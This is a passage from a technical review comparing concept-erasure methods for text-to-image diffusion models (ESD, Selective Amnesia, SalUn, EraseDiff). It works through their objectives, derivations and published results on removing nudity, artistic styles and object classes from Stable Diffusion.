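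Their panel of 13 people found the same with modern artists. Images that imitated an erased artist scored 1.12 out of 5 for resemblance to the artist's real work, down from 3.21 before erasure. When ESD-x had erased a different artist, the imitations still scored 2.92. This loss is small but probably real, since the margins of error (0.15 and 0.18) barely overlap.

Erasing a phrase with ESD-x also affects other phrases with similar meanings. Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then prompted the models with the tower's name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. The text encoder gives phrases with similar meanings similar vectors, so changing the response to one phrase changes the response to its neighbours. This makes the erasure harder to avoid by rewording,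 but it also means ESD-x can't completely confine the erasure to one name.

ESD-u is used mainly for nudity, because nudity often appears in images when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u and ESD-x on the sexual category of I2P, using two automatic classifiers to flag unsuitable images. The classifiers flagged 35% of images from the original model, 23% after ESD-x-3 and 12% after ESD-u-3. ESD-u-1 has a third of the strength of ESD-x-3 but still did better, with 16% of images flagged.

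ESD-u also damages unrelated images. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn, the share of images from the other nine classes that a classifier recognised fell on average from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn did the most damage, reducing the share from 75.8% to 49.4%. Nothing in the loss discourages this damage, because the loss includes only the class being erased.

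Heng and Soh found the same trade-off with Selective Amnesia, which uses a different loss. They made the model forget Angelina Jolie in two ways, by training all layers and by training only cross-attention. Training all layers slightly changed how the model drew Jennifer Aniston, but hardly affected Oprah Winfrey or Jackie Chan. Training only cross-attention left all three unchanged. The original model also draws Jolie when prompted for the film *Maleficent*, even if the prompt doesn't name her, and the version with all layers trained replaced her in these images too. The cross-attention version generalised less well to such prompts. Heng and Soh judged these results by eye and call the last one anecdotal.

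### Does nudity need ESD-u?

For a while, researchers largely accepted that erasing nudity requires training more than the cross-attention parameters. *DuMo* (2025) argues that removing nudity means putting clothes on the people in the picture, which is a visual change as well as a change in how the model processes the prompt. It therefore trains all the parameters of its erasure module for nudity, but only the cross-attention parameters for concepts tied to the text.

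Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, had already produced evidence against this. Their method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), trains only the cross-attention layers. It teaches the model to treat the target prompt like an empty one, which is what ESD would do at $\eta = 0$. Unlike ESD, SDD generates the half-finished images for training with a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the weights so far. As this copy gradually forgets, it keeps producing whatever nudity is left, and training then targets that.

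Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 images from prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". The first two results below come from NudeNet, and the FID comes from 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Layers trained | Images classed as unsafe | Images with exposed body parts | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 74.18% | 32.14% | 16.64 |
| ESD-x-3 | Cross-attention | 14.32% | 2.98% | 18.52 |
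| ESD-u-1 | All others | 11.30% | 2.00% | 17.03 |
| ESD-u-3 | All others | 4.44% | 0.48% | 18.50 |
| SDD | Cross-attention | 2.78% | 0.60% | 17.36 |

SDD leaves fewer unsafe images than either version of ESD-u, although ESD-u-3 does slightly better on exposed body parts. With the same loss and strength, ESD-u-3 leaves less than a third as many unsafe images as ESD-x-3, which still supports Gandikota and colleagues. So the choice of layers matters a great deal for ESD, but a different training method can make up for a weaker choice.

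The prompts may have favoured SDD, because each contains the word "body", an obvious cue for the cross-attention layers. Many I2P prompts produce nudity through an artist's name or a style, and a method that changes how the model processes the prompt has to generalise further to work on those.

Later papers differ on which layers to train. To erase nudity, Bui and colleagues followed ESD and trained only the layers outside cross-attention. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) trains cross-attention instead, and makes up for changing fewer weights by using varied prompts such as "nudity man" and "nudity portrait". *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that making the cross-attention layers sparse, with many weights at zero, improves nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *ForceForget* (2026) warns that changing self-attention might harm innocent pictures of people, and that preventing this takes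 extra harmless images as a reference. This objection applies to ESD-u, which uses no such images.

### Selective Amnesia starts from Bayes' rule

Heng and Soh wanted the weights that would be most probable if the model had only ever had the retained data $D_r$. In the language of Bayes' rule, they wanted to maximise the posterior $p(\theta|D_r)$. They didn't have the training data, but they did have a model trained on $D_r$ and the forget set $D_f$ together. If the two sets are independent once the weights are given, Bayes' rule connects the two posteriors:

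$$p(\theta|D_f, D_r) \propto p(D_f|\theta)\, p(\theta|D_r)$$

Dividing by $p(D_f|\theta)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(\theta|D_r) = \log p(\theta|D_f, D_r) - \log p(D_f|\theta) + C$$

where $C$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $\theta$. The first term rewards weights that are plausible given all the data, and this is what protects the rest of the model. The second rewards weights that make the forget set unlikely.

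Nobody can calculate the first term exactly, but its peak is known. The original weights $\theta^*$ came from training on all the data, so they should sit at or near the maximum. The Laplace approximation replaces the curve around a peak with an upside-down parabola, which gives the Fisher penalty:

$$\log p(\theta|D_f, D_r) \approx -\lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ sets how steeply the parabola falls for weight $i$. To estimate it, one samples images from the original model, calculates how strongly a small change in the weight would affect each image's log-likelihood, and averages the squared results. Because the log-likelihood of a diffusion model is intractable, Heng and Soh use the gradient of the ELBO instead.

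Suppose a model has two weights, and two sample images give gradients of 2 and −2 for the first weight and 0.1 and −0.1 for the second. The gradients average to zero for both weights, but their squares average to $F_1 = 4$ and $F_2 = 0.01$. With $\lambda = 50$, the value Heng and Soh use for Stable Diffusion, moving the first weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of $50 \times \frac{4}{2} \times 0.25 = 25$, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0625. The second weight could move 20 times as far as the first for the same penalty, so most of the forgetting should happen in weights like it.

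This version of the penalty is diagonal, meaning that it treats each weight separately. The full Fisher matrix also captures how pairs of weights jointly affect the output, but it has $n^2$ entries for $n$ weights, far too many for a large network. Leaving out these joint effects makes the penalty less accurate. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes nothing, yet the diagonal version penalizes both changes. Raising both by 0.5 changes the output a lot, but the diagonal penalty is only half of what the full matrix would give.

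The penalty also partly protects the ability to draw the target, because the derivation uses it to approximate the posterior given all the data, including the forget set. How much it does so depends on the images used to estimate $F_i$. For Stable Diffusion, these were 5,000 images generated from random prompts written by GPT-3.5, and few of them are likely to show Brad Pitt. They probably show plenty of men, though, and the weights for drawing men must overlap with those for drawing Pitt.

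### Replay, and what happens without it

In early experiments the penalty wasn't enough, and the model gradually lost its ability to draw the concepts it was supposed to keep. Heng and Soh therefore added generative replay, in which a model generates examples of what it has already learned and keeps training on them.

To fit replay into the derivation, they add $\log p(D_r|\theta)$ to both sides of the rearranged equation. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes $2\log p(\theta|D_r) - \log p(\theta)$ plus a constant. If all weights are equally plausible before training, $\log p(\theta)$ is constant too, and dividing by two leaves

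$$\log p(\theta|D_r) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[-\log p(D_f|\theta) - \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 + \log p(D_r|\theta)\Big] + C$$

Adding replay helps because the parabola is a good approximation only close to $\theta^*$, and forgetting moves the weights away from there. Replay directly measures whether the model can still draw the retained images. If every term were exact, adding it wouldn't help, because both versions of the equation have the same maximum.

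Putting the surrogate images in place of the term that lowers the target's likelihood gives the full objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x|c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x|\theta,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)\,p_r(c)}\big[\log p(x|\theta,c)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $p_r(c)$ is the distribution of prompts to remember. In Stable Diffusion, the 5,000 images that served to estimate the Fisher information also serve as the replay set.

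Heng and Soh tested the two protections on a small CIFAR-10 generator trained to forget airplanes. In the table, precision measures how realistic the generated images of the other nine classes are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they cover. Higher is better for both.

| Setting | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
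| Replay, $\lambda = 1$ | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| Replay, $\lambda = 10$ | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| Replay, $\lambda = 50$ | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 |
| Replay, $\lambda = 100$ | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| No replay, $\lambda = 10$ | 126 | 0.0296 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

The model is ruined without replay, but with replay and a weak penalty it still works, though its FID doubles. Replay therefore provides most of the protection, and the penalty helps. The table has no run with replay and no penalty, so it can't show exactly how much the penalty contributes.

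The last column is harder to explain, because a weaker penalty should make forgetting easier, yet at $\lambda = 1$ the classifier still assigned airplanes a probability of 0.700. Heng and Soh don't say why. Their method replaced airplanes with random pixels, and a classifier trained on photographs may respond unpredictably to half-formed noise. The rise from 0.142 to 0.235 between $\lambda = 50$ and $\lambda = 100$ is expected, since a strong penalty should start to preserve the target.

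The FID is better than the original model's, which is suspicious because the method is only supposed to prevent damage. Precision rose while recall fell, which Heng and Soh interpret as slight overfitting to the replayed images. The effect was larger on STL-10, another ten-class photo collection, where recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713 and the FID worsened from 14.5 to 18.0. They attribute this to the small replay set of 5,000 images. They used the same number for Stable Diffusion, where the images have to represent everything the model can generate.

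### SalUn freezes half the weights

Fan and colleagues start from the idea that large networks are partly modular, so some weights matter much more than others for a given concept. Their method, SalUn, identifies the weights that matter most for the target concept and trains only those.

It does so with a single calculation before training. Take the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the forget set, $\ell_{\mathrm{MSE}}(\theta; D_f)$, and compute its gradient at the original weights $\theta_o$. A large entry, positive or negative, means that changing this weight would strongly affect how well the model draws the target. The mask $m$ is 1 for every weight whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold $\gamma$, and 0 for the others:

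$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\mathrm{MSE}}(\theta; D_f)|_{\theta = \theta_o} \ge \gamma\,\big)$$

Training multiplies each update by the mask, so a weight with a 0 never changes. Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median, which leaves half the weights trainable. For four weights with gradients of 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.05, the median size is halfway between 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.25:

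| Weight | Gradient | Size | Mask | Update that training proposes | Update applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

The third weight stays frozen even though training proposes the largest change for it, because the mask depends only on the gradients at the start. (The paper speaks of the median of the gradient vector. It must mean the median of the sizes, because the signed median here is 0.025 and all four weights would pass.)

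SalUn's mask is computed without the retained data. A weight that matters for nude people probably matters for people in general, and SalUn will still train it, whereas the Fisher penalty in Selective Amnesia would hold it in place. The two calculations can also give different results because they average and square in a different order. If two images give a weight gradients of 2 and −2, SalUn averages them first, gets zero and freezes the weight as irrelevant. The Fisher calculation squares the gradients before averaging them, so it gets 4 and treats the weight as important.

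SalUn's other protection is the ordinary training loss on the retained data. This loss has a weight $\beta$ of 0.5 for Stable Diffusion but only 0.001 for the small CIFAR-10 generator. When the target is nudity, the retained images all show clothed people, so the mask is the only protection for nearly everything else Stable Diffusion can draw, such as buses and landscapes.

Fan and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random one on the small CIFAR-10 generator to show that the choice of weights matters. With the random mask, the prompt for the erased airplane class produced noise, and several other classes came out visibly worse. Neither problem appeared with SalUn's mask. The comparison consists of sample images without scores, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so it is at best weak evidence about Stable Diffusion.

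In a test of SalUn's mask size, freezing only 10% of the weights erased the airplane but lowered image quality, and freezing 90% failed to erase it. Freezing half was a good compromise for this generator, but the SalUn paper cautions that this setting isn't universal. In image classification, the best share of frozen weights rose with the amount of data to forget.

Fan and colleagues have firmer evidence for image classifiers, because they could compare their results with a model retrained from scratch. When the task was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, random labelling alone produced a model that differed from the retrained one by an average of 7.15 percentage points across four measures. Adding the mask cut this to 1.15. Almost all of the improvement came from one measure, based on an attack that tries to work out whether a picture was in the training data. The gap on that measure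 shrank from 24.48 points to 1.51, while the gap in unlearning accuracy barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.39. The mask clearly helped with privacy in a classifier, but this is little evidence of how it affects a generator's image quality.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the mask with ESD's choice of layers. To erase nudity, it ranks the weights outside cross-attention by their gradients and trains only the top 10%. For artistic styles and celebrities, it trains all the attention layers without a mask.

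### EraseDiff corrects each update

SalUn adds its two losses together with a fixed weight. Wu and colleagues write this common approach as

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_f(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the training loss on the retained data and $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the forgetting loss. They object that the two gradients often conflict. When they tracked the updates of a CIFAR-10 generator that was forgetting airplanes, the weighted sum alternated between the two goals. An update that served retention tended to work against forgetting, and the other way round.

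They therefore restate the task as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\phi\, \mathcal{L}_f(\phi)$$

The inner problem finds weights that forget as well as possible, and the outer problem chooses, among those, the weights that keep the most. Here $\phi$ is a copy of the weights that starts at $\theta$. Nested problems are slow and unstable to solve directly, so Wu and colleagues turn the inner one into a constraint:

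$$g(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) - \min_\phi \mathcal{L}_f(\phi) \le 0$$

The minimum in this expression is called the value function. $\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)$ can't be lower than this minimum, so $g$ is never negative. The constraint can therefore hold only when $g = 0$, which means no further forgetting is possible.

Each round of training then works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and take $K$ gradient steps on the forgetting loss alone, to estimate how low it can go.
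2. Subtract the copy's forgetting loss from the current one to get $g$.
3. Compute the retention gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_r$ and the forgetting gradient $\nabla g$.
4. Find the update $\delta$ that is closest to the retention gradient but still reduces $g$ by a minimum amount, and subtract a small multiple of it from the weights.

The fourth step is a small optimisation problem of its own:

$$\min_\delta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_r - \delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \nabla g^\top \delta \ge \eta\, \|\nabla g\|_2^2$$

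The number $\eta$ sets how much progress on forgetting each update must make (it has nothing to do with ESD's $\eta$). This problem has an exact solution, so no inner search is necessary:

$$\delta = \nabla\mathcal{L}_r + \lambda_t \nabla g, \qquad \lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \eta - \frac{\nabla g^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}_r}{\|\nabla g\|_2^2}\right\}$$

The update is still a weighted sum of the two gradients, but the weight $\lambda_t$ changes at every step. If following the retention gradient alone would reduce the forgetting loss enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero and the update is just that gradient. The more the two gradients conflict, the larger $\lambda_t$ becomes.

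Take a model with two weights, a retention gradient of $(1, 0)$, a forgetting gradient of $(-1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The product of the two gradients is $-1$, so they conflict, and the squared length of the forgetting gradient is 2. This gives

$$\lambda_t = 0.1 - \frac{-1}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \delta = (1, 0) + 0.6 \times (-1, 1) = (0.4,\, 0.6)$$

To find the effect on a loss, multiply the update by that loss's gradient and reverse the sign, because training subtracts the update.

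| Weight on forgetting | Update | Retention loss, per unit of step size | Forgetting loss, per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff, 0.6 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.7 | +0.4 |

EraseDiff lowers both losses, while the fixed weight of 0.3 strengthens what the model has learned about the target. Any fixed weight between 0.5 and 1 would have worked as well as EraseDiff here. But the right range changes from step to step, and a single weight chosen in advance can't adjust to it.

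The correction guarantees progress only on forgetting. If the forgetting gradient were $(-1, 0.1)$, almost the exact opposite of the retention gradient, $\lambda_t$ would be about 1.09 and the update about $(-0.09, 0.11)$. The forgetting loss would fall, but the retention loss would rise. So when the two goals conflict this strongly, EraseDiff favors forgetting over retention. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, in which FID tended to get worse as $\eta$ increased.

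FID also got worse with more inner steps $K$. This is puzzling, because if the copy's loss is treated as a constant, the gradient of $g$ is just the gradient of the forgetting loss, and the copy has no influence on the update. The code may treat the copy differently than the simplest reading of the formula suggests.

### What the Pareto theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point of their algorithm, where the updates stop changing the weights, is Pareto optimal for the two losses, meaning that no other weights lower one loss without raising the other. They present this as a sign of a balanced trade-off, but Pareto optimality does not guarantee balance.

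The proof assumes that the $K$ inner steps find the true minimum of the forgetting loss, and it compares the solution only with nearby weights. The result is therefore local at best, and much better weights might exist elsewhere. In practice, training also stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has reached a stationary point.

A Pareto-optimal model can still strongly favour one loss over the other. For example, one loss can be as low as possible while the other is only as low as that allows. EraseDiff aims for this kind of extreme, because its constraint requires more forgetting until the forgetting gradient reaches zero. Pareto optimality also isn't unique to EraseDiff, since weights that actually minimise a fixed weighted sum of the two losses are Pareto optimal too.

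The biggest gap is that the two losses don't measure everything users care about. For nudity, the retained data show only people wearing clothes. A model that ignored its prompt and always drew a clothed person would have zero forgetting loss, because it would make the same prediction for "nudity" as for "a photo of pokemon". Its retention loss could be as low as possible, because it would only be tested on clothed people. The model would then be Pareto optimal even though it couldn't draw anything else, such as a bus. EraseDiff is unlikely to produce such a model, since it starts from a good model and trains briefly, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

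A method can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be Pareto-dominated on the actual measures, meaning that another method is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Wu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results come close to this. Selective Amnesia beat the version of EraseDiff that replaced airplanes with another class on both FID (8.19 against 8.66) and the probability of an airplane (0.06 against 0.24). EraseDiff did better only on variety, with a recall of 0.77 against 0.75.

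### What to expect on the four measures

These designs lead to different predictions for Stable Diffusion, at least when the target is nudity.

ESD should stay closest to the original model in image fidelity, because it is the only one of the four methods that doesn't train on a fixed set of images, which a model can overfit. Selective Amnesia's replay set is the most varied, but the original model generated it with a guidance scale of 7.5, which reduces variety. Users then apply guidance again when they generate new images, so the results may look fine individually and still have a poor FID. SalUn and EraseDiff train on pictures of clothed people, which should make their other images look more like those pictures. EraseDiff's correction might reduce this effect, but it can only detect damage that shows up in those same pictures.

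Selective Amnesia should best preserve the model's ability to follow prompts, because it is the only method of the four that trains on thousands of different prompts with matching images. SalUn looks most likely to weaken this ability. Its retained data have a single caption, so training barely penalises the model for relying less on the prompt. EraseDiff has the same weakness. ESD doesn't train the model to follow prompts either, but the target prompt is the only one for which it trains the model to change its output.

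None of the four methods compares the edited model's predictions with the original's on harmless prompts, so how well they preserve other outputs depends on how far the weights drift. Selective Amnesia's penalty and SalUn's mask limit this drift directly. ESD-x should change unrelated images the least, an advantage ESD-u lacks. Xiang and colleagues protect the model's other outputs directly by keeping a frozen copy of the original and training the edited model to match its predictions on images without the target concept.

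Models trained with Selective Amnesia should still generate the most nudity, because the method penalizes large changes to weights used for both nude and clothed people. ESD-u and SalUn have no comparable constraint, and EraseDiff prioritizes forgetting whenever it conflicts with preserving the rest of the model. ESD-x should work well on prompts that name the target and less well on those that only hint at it.

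## The four methods tested side by side

Wu, Hayat and colleagues, who developed EraseDiff, compared all four methods on one task, erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They reported the results in *EraseDiff* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the method. For each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, they generated one image and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. To check what else had changed, they generated images for 30,000 COCO captions and calculated the CLIP score and the FID against real photographs.

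EraseDiff used a pokemon as the replacement and changed only the layers outside cross-attention, the same ones as ESD-u.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Nudity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.97 | 31.32 | None |
| ESD | 15.76 | 30.33 | Less than EraseDiff |
| Selective Amnesia | 25.58 | 31.03 | Less than EraseDiff |
| SalUn | 25.06 | 28.91 | Most |
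| EraseDiff | 17.01 | 30.58 | Second most |

Much of this follows from how the methods are designed. ESD doesn't train on a fixed set of images, and its FID hardly changed. Selective Amnesia keeps training on thousands of varied prompts, and its CLIP score fell by only 0.29. SalUn's CLIP score fell by 2.41, more than twice as much as ESD's.

EraseDiff's FID rose by only 1.04, compared with 9.09 for SalUn, even though both methods trained on equally narrow sets of retained images. EraseDiff's gradient correction may explain the difference, but the two methods also used different replacement concepts and trained different weights, so the table doesn't isolate the correction's effect.

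The paper's appendix has exact counts for ESD-u and EraseDiff. They come from an earlier run, in which EraseDiff trained on about 100 images of clothed people instead of about 400.

| Body parts detected in the I2P images | Original model | ESD-u | EraseDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks | 416 | 63 | 16 |
| Feet, armpits and bellies | 327 | 57 | 12 |
| Total | 743 | 120 | 28 |

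On the I2P prompts, ESD-u removed 84% of the detections and EraseDiff removed 96%. The two methods were nearly equal on prompts that ask for nudity more directly. On 1,000 images from the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", detections fell from 3,632 to 12 with ESD-u and to 2 with EraseDiff.

These totals are an imperfect measure of nudity removal, because 44% of the original model's I2P detections were feet, armpits and bellies. A method that covered only these body parts would score well without removing any nudity.

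### Which methods dominate others

A method is Pareto-dominated if another method is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose the dominated method.

ESD and EraseDiff both beat SalUn on both FID and CLIP score. ESD has the best FID of the four methods and Selective Amnesia has the best CLIP score, with EraseDiff between them on both metrics. Selective Amnesia has a better CLIP score than SalUn, and would beat it on both metrics if its FID were 0.53 lower.

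SalUn removes the most nudity, so once forgetting counts as a third measure, no method dominates any other. ESD, Selective Amnesia and SalUn each come first on one measure, while EraseDiff comes second on all three, which makes it the compromise. Adding a fourth measure, such as consistency with the original model, couldn't make one method dominate another, because in every pair each method already beats the other on at least one measure.

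This is a weak kind of success, because a method can avoid being dominated by winning narrowly on one measure and losing badly on the rest. The alternative is to combine the measures into one score. Eval-Learn's *Concepts*, the documentation for a testing toolkit, describes such a score for nudity, calculated as the harmonic mean of forgetting, retention and resistance to attack. A single score ranks every method, but it also fixes how much image quality can be lost for a given gain in forgetting. An artist and a company hosting a public image service would probably disagree about that trade-off.

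Whether one method dominates another can also depend on a single setting. If EraseDiff replaces the erased concept with a clothed person instead of a pokemon, ESD dominates it on the two quality measures, though by only 0.02 on CLIP score.

### Erasing ten object classes

The EraseDiff work also includes a comparison on Imagenette, with each of the ten classes erased in turn. Selective Amnesia isn't in it.

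| Method | Average UA (higher is better) | Average FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99.40% | 1.49 |
| SalUn | 99.82% | 1.22 |
| EraseDiff | 99.91% | 1.11 |

EraseDiff dominates the other two here, but I would be misreading the table to call that a clear win.

The figures for ESD and SalUn come from the SalUn paper, so different teams generated the images behind the three rows. EraseDiff leads SalUn in UA by less than one image in a thousand.

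The FID lead comes from a single class, the tench. For one class to create a lead of 0.11 in a ten-class average, the two scores on that class must differ by about 1.1. But when Wu and colleagues compared the methods directly on the tench alone, EraseDiff had an FID of 1.29, ESD 1.36 and SalUn 1.49, so EraseDiff and SalUn differed by only 0.20. They also reran SalUn and got a UA of 99.88% and an FID of 1.29. SalUn's FID thus differed by 0.07 between the two teams, which makes a lead of 0.11 weak evidence.

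The tench comparison has another oddity. The original model's FID was 4.89, so all three erased models scored much better than the model they came from. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra training improved the images. This is plausible for SalUn and EraseDiff, which train on retained images, but ESD has none. (FID also depends on the reference photographs and the number of images, which is partly why these values are so far below those for COCO.)

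All three methods lowered the classifier's probability of a tench from 0.74, for the original model, to 0.00. But Wu and colleagues show images from their own erased model that still have some of the fish's visual traits. So a UA near 100% means that the classifier no longer picks the label "tench", but traces of the fish can remain. The comparison also does not include retain accuracy, on which ESD-u lost 15 percentage points in Gandikota and colleagues' Imagenette test.

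### What a developer's own test can show

Results are easier to compare when one method's developers test every method themselves than when the figures come from separate papers, because the prompts, detector and reference images are the same throughout. This applies to the nudity comparison but mostly not to the Imagenette table.

The developers also choose the settings, and they know their own method best. Wu and colleagues tried EraseDiff with two replacements and put the better result in their main table. They report no similar search for the other three methods. The table gives one number per method with no margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much the results would change in a second run.

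Researchers also choose the measures they use to compare methods. In a test of making a small CIFAR-10 generator forget airplanes, SalUn lowered the classifier's probability of an airplane to 0.00, while the main version of EraseDiff left it at 0.22. Wu and colleagues argue that EraseDiff nevertheless erased more, because the entropy of the classifier's answers was 2.02 for EraseDiff and 0.04 for SalUn. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes (the maximum is 2.30) and low when it is confident.

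High entropy means the images are hard to recognise. SalUn's low entropy probably means its model generated clear images of something other than an airplane, which many users would prefer. EraseDiff is designed to replace nudity with something recognisable, so a perfect image of a pokemon would count against it on this measure.

The most credible results in such a test are the ones unfavorable to the testers' own method. Wu and colleagues report that ESD had a better FID than their method, EraseDiff, that Selective Amnesia had a better CLIP score than EraseDiff, and that SalUn removed more nudity. EraseDiff's 8-point FID advantage over SalUn is also large enough to take seriously, at least for the settings they ran, but its small lead on Imagenette is not.

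### Running time and memory

Wu and colleagues measured cost on the small CIFAR-10 generator, averaging the times over five runs. They left out ESD.

| Method | Time (minutes) | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 140.00 | 3,352 |
| SalUn | 28.17 | 4,336 |
| EraseDiff | 12.70 | 3,360 |

The times cover only the forgetting stage, not the Fisher calculation that Selective Amnesia needs beforehand or the gradient calculation behind SalUn's mask, so both methods take longer in total than the times show. The memory figures include both calculations. SalUn needed 29% more memory than EraseDiff.

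In UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for erasing artistic styles and objects, the order is reversed, with SalUn taking 667 seconds and EraseDiff 1,567. The benchmark isn't entirely independent, since Fan and at least two other SalUn developers co-wrote it. Each team found its own method more than twice as fast as the other's.

Both results could be right. Each EraseDiff update is slow because of its inner steps, but the total time depends on the number of updates, and EraseDiff ran only about 300 on CIFAR-10. Its training setup also changed between versions of the paper, so a time measured with one version may not hold for another.

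On Stable Diffusion, the difference in running time matters little in practice, since even 1,567 seconds is only 26 minutes. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports times of 6 minutes 37 seconds for ESD-u, 7 minutes 22 seconds for ESD-x and 8 minutes 10 seconds for SalUn on a single GPU, so choosing the fastest would save less than two minutes.

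### A test by outside researchers

Chen and colleagues, who developed none of the four methods, studied 13 ways of suppressing NSFW ("not safe for work") images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. These include ESD and SalUn but not Selective Amnesia or EraseDiff, so their results cover only part of the four-way comparison.

Chen and colleagues combined I2P with three other sets of prompts and generated 8,015 images from the original model. Three experts labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror. The team used these labels to choose an automatic detector, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it whether each image showed the unwanted content. Their main measure, the erasure proportion, is the percentage by which a method reduces the number of images that the detector flags.

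For ESD, they varied the words that name the target, using either "nudity" alone or four words ("nudity", "sex", "seductive" and "genitalia"). For SalUn, they varied the number of training images. The FID and CLIP scores below come from 10,000 COCO captions. The CLIP scores are all lower than in Wu and colleagues' test, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Method and setting | Nudity removed on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
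|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, one word | 72.11% | 19.25 | 26.39 |
| ESD-u, four words | 64.00% | 15.30 | 25.34 |
| ESD-x, one word | 48.48% | 18.58 | 25.80 |
| ESD-x, four words | 42.19% | 18.98 | 25.62 |
| SalUn, 20 images | 24.75% | 17.85 | 26.19 |
| SalUn, 200 images | 80.93% | 18.14 | 25.54 |
| SalUn, 1,000 images | 97.06% | 23.68 | 24.69 |

With 1,000 images, SalUn performs much as it did in Wu and colleagues' test. It removes nearly all the nudity, but every version of ESD beats it on both quality measures. With 200 images, SalUn still removes more nudity than any version of ESD, and no version beats it on both quality measures. Its FID is also 5.54 points better than with 1,000 images.

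SalUn's FID of 25.06 in the four-method table may therefore reflect a large training set more than any fixed property of the method. Fan and colleagues used 800 images of nudity in their own work, which is closer to the larger setting. A fair comparison would show each method at several strengths, since each has a setting that trades image quality for forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the methods removed harmless body parts along with the sexual ones. They took the percentage reduction in breasts, genitals and buttocks and subtracted the reduction in feet, armpits and bellies. A positive score means the erasure concentrates on nudity. ESD-x scored 10.33 points, ESD-u −0.30 and SalUn −6.38, the worst of all 13 methods. Chen and colleagues think SalUn learns from its nude training images to treat the whole body as nudity. The same calculation on Wu and colleagues' earlier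 counts gives about 2 points for ESD-u and roughly zero for EraseDiff, so EraseDiff doesn't seem to target nudity specifically either.

When an attack algorithm wrote prompts to bring nudity back, SalUn removed 73.72% of the nudity, compared with 44.33% for ESD-u and 10.86% for ESD-x.

Results for nudity don't carry over to other themes. On I2P, SalUn with 200 images removed 76.08% of violent images but only 35.87% of horror. ESD-u with the shorter word lists removed 14.99% and 6.68%. ESD-x did better than ESD-u on both themes, at 34.87% and 17.25%, although ESD-u did better on nudity. More training images helped SalUn remove horror, but at 1,000 images its FID rose to 46.57. Horror often depends on mood and atmosphere, as Chen and colleagues point out, so it is a less specific target than a body part or a weapon.

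ESD also did badly when it erased all three themes at once, using a list of 14 words. ESD-u reduced unsafe I2P images by just 6.40%, compared with 62.21% for SalUn. Nudity appeared in more than a third of the unsafe images the original model generated for these prompts, so ESD-u had probably lost most of its effect on nudity as well. Chen and colleagues blame training settings that need adjusting for each concept, a problem they consider especially severe for ESD-u.

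## Forgetting: how much of the concept is still generated

Whether a test finds that a model still generates an erased concept depends on the input. A model may no longer draw a dog when the prompt is "dog" but still draw one when the prompt is "a loyal companion with a wagging tail". It may draw no dog for either prompt but still complete an image of a dog that the original model has partly generated. "Erased" can therefore mean that the model doesn't generate the concept when the prompt names it, that it doesn't when the prompt only implies it, or that the concept is no longer in the model at all.

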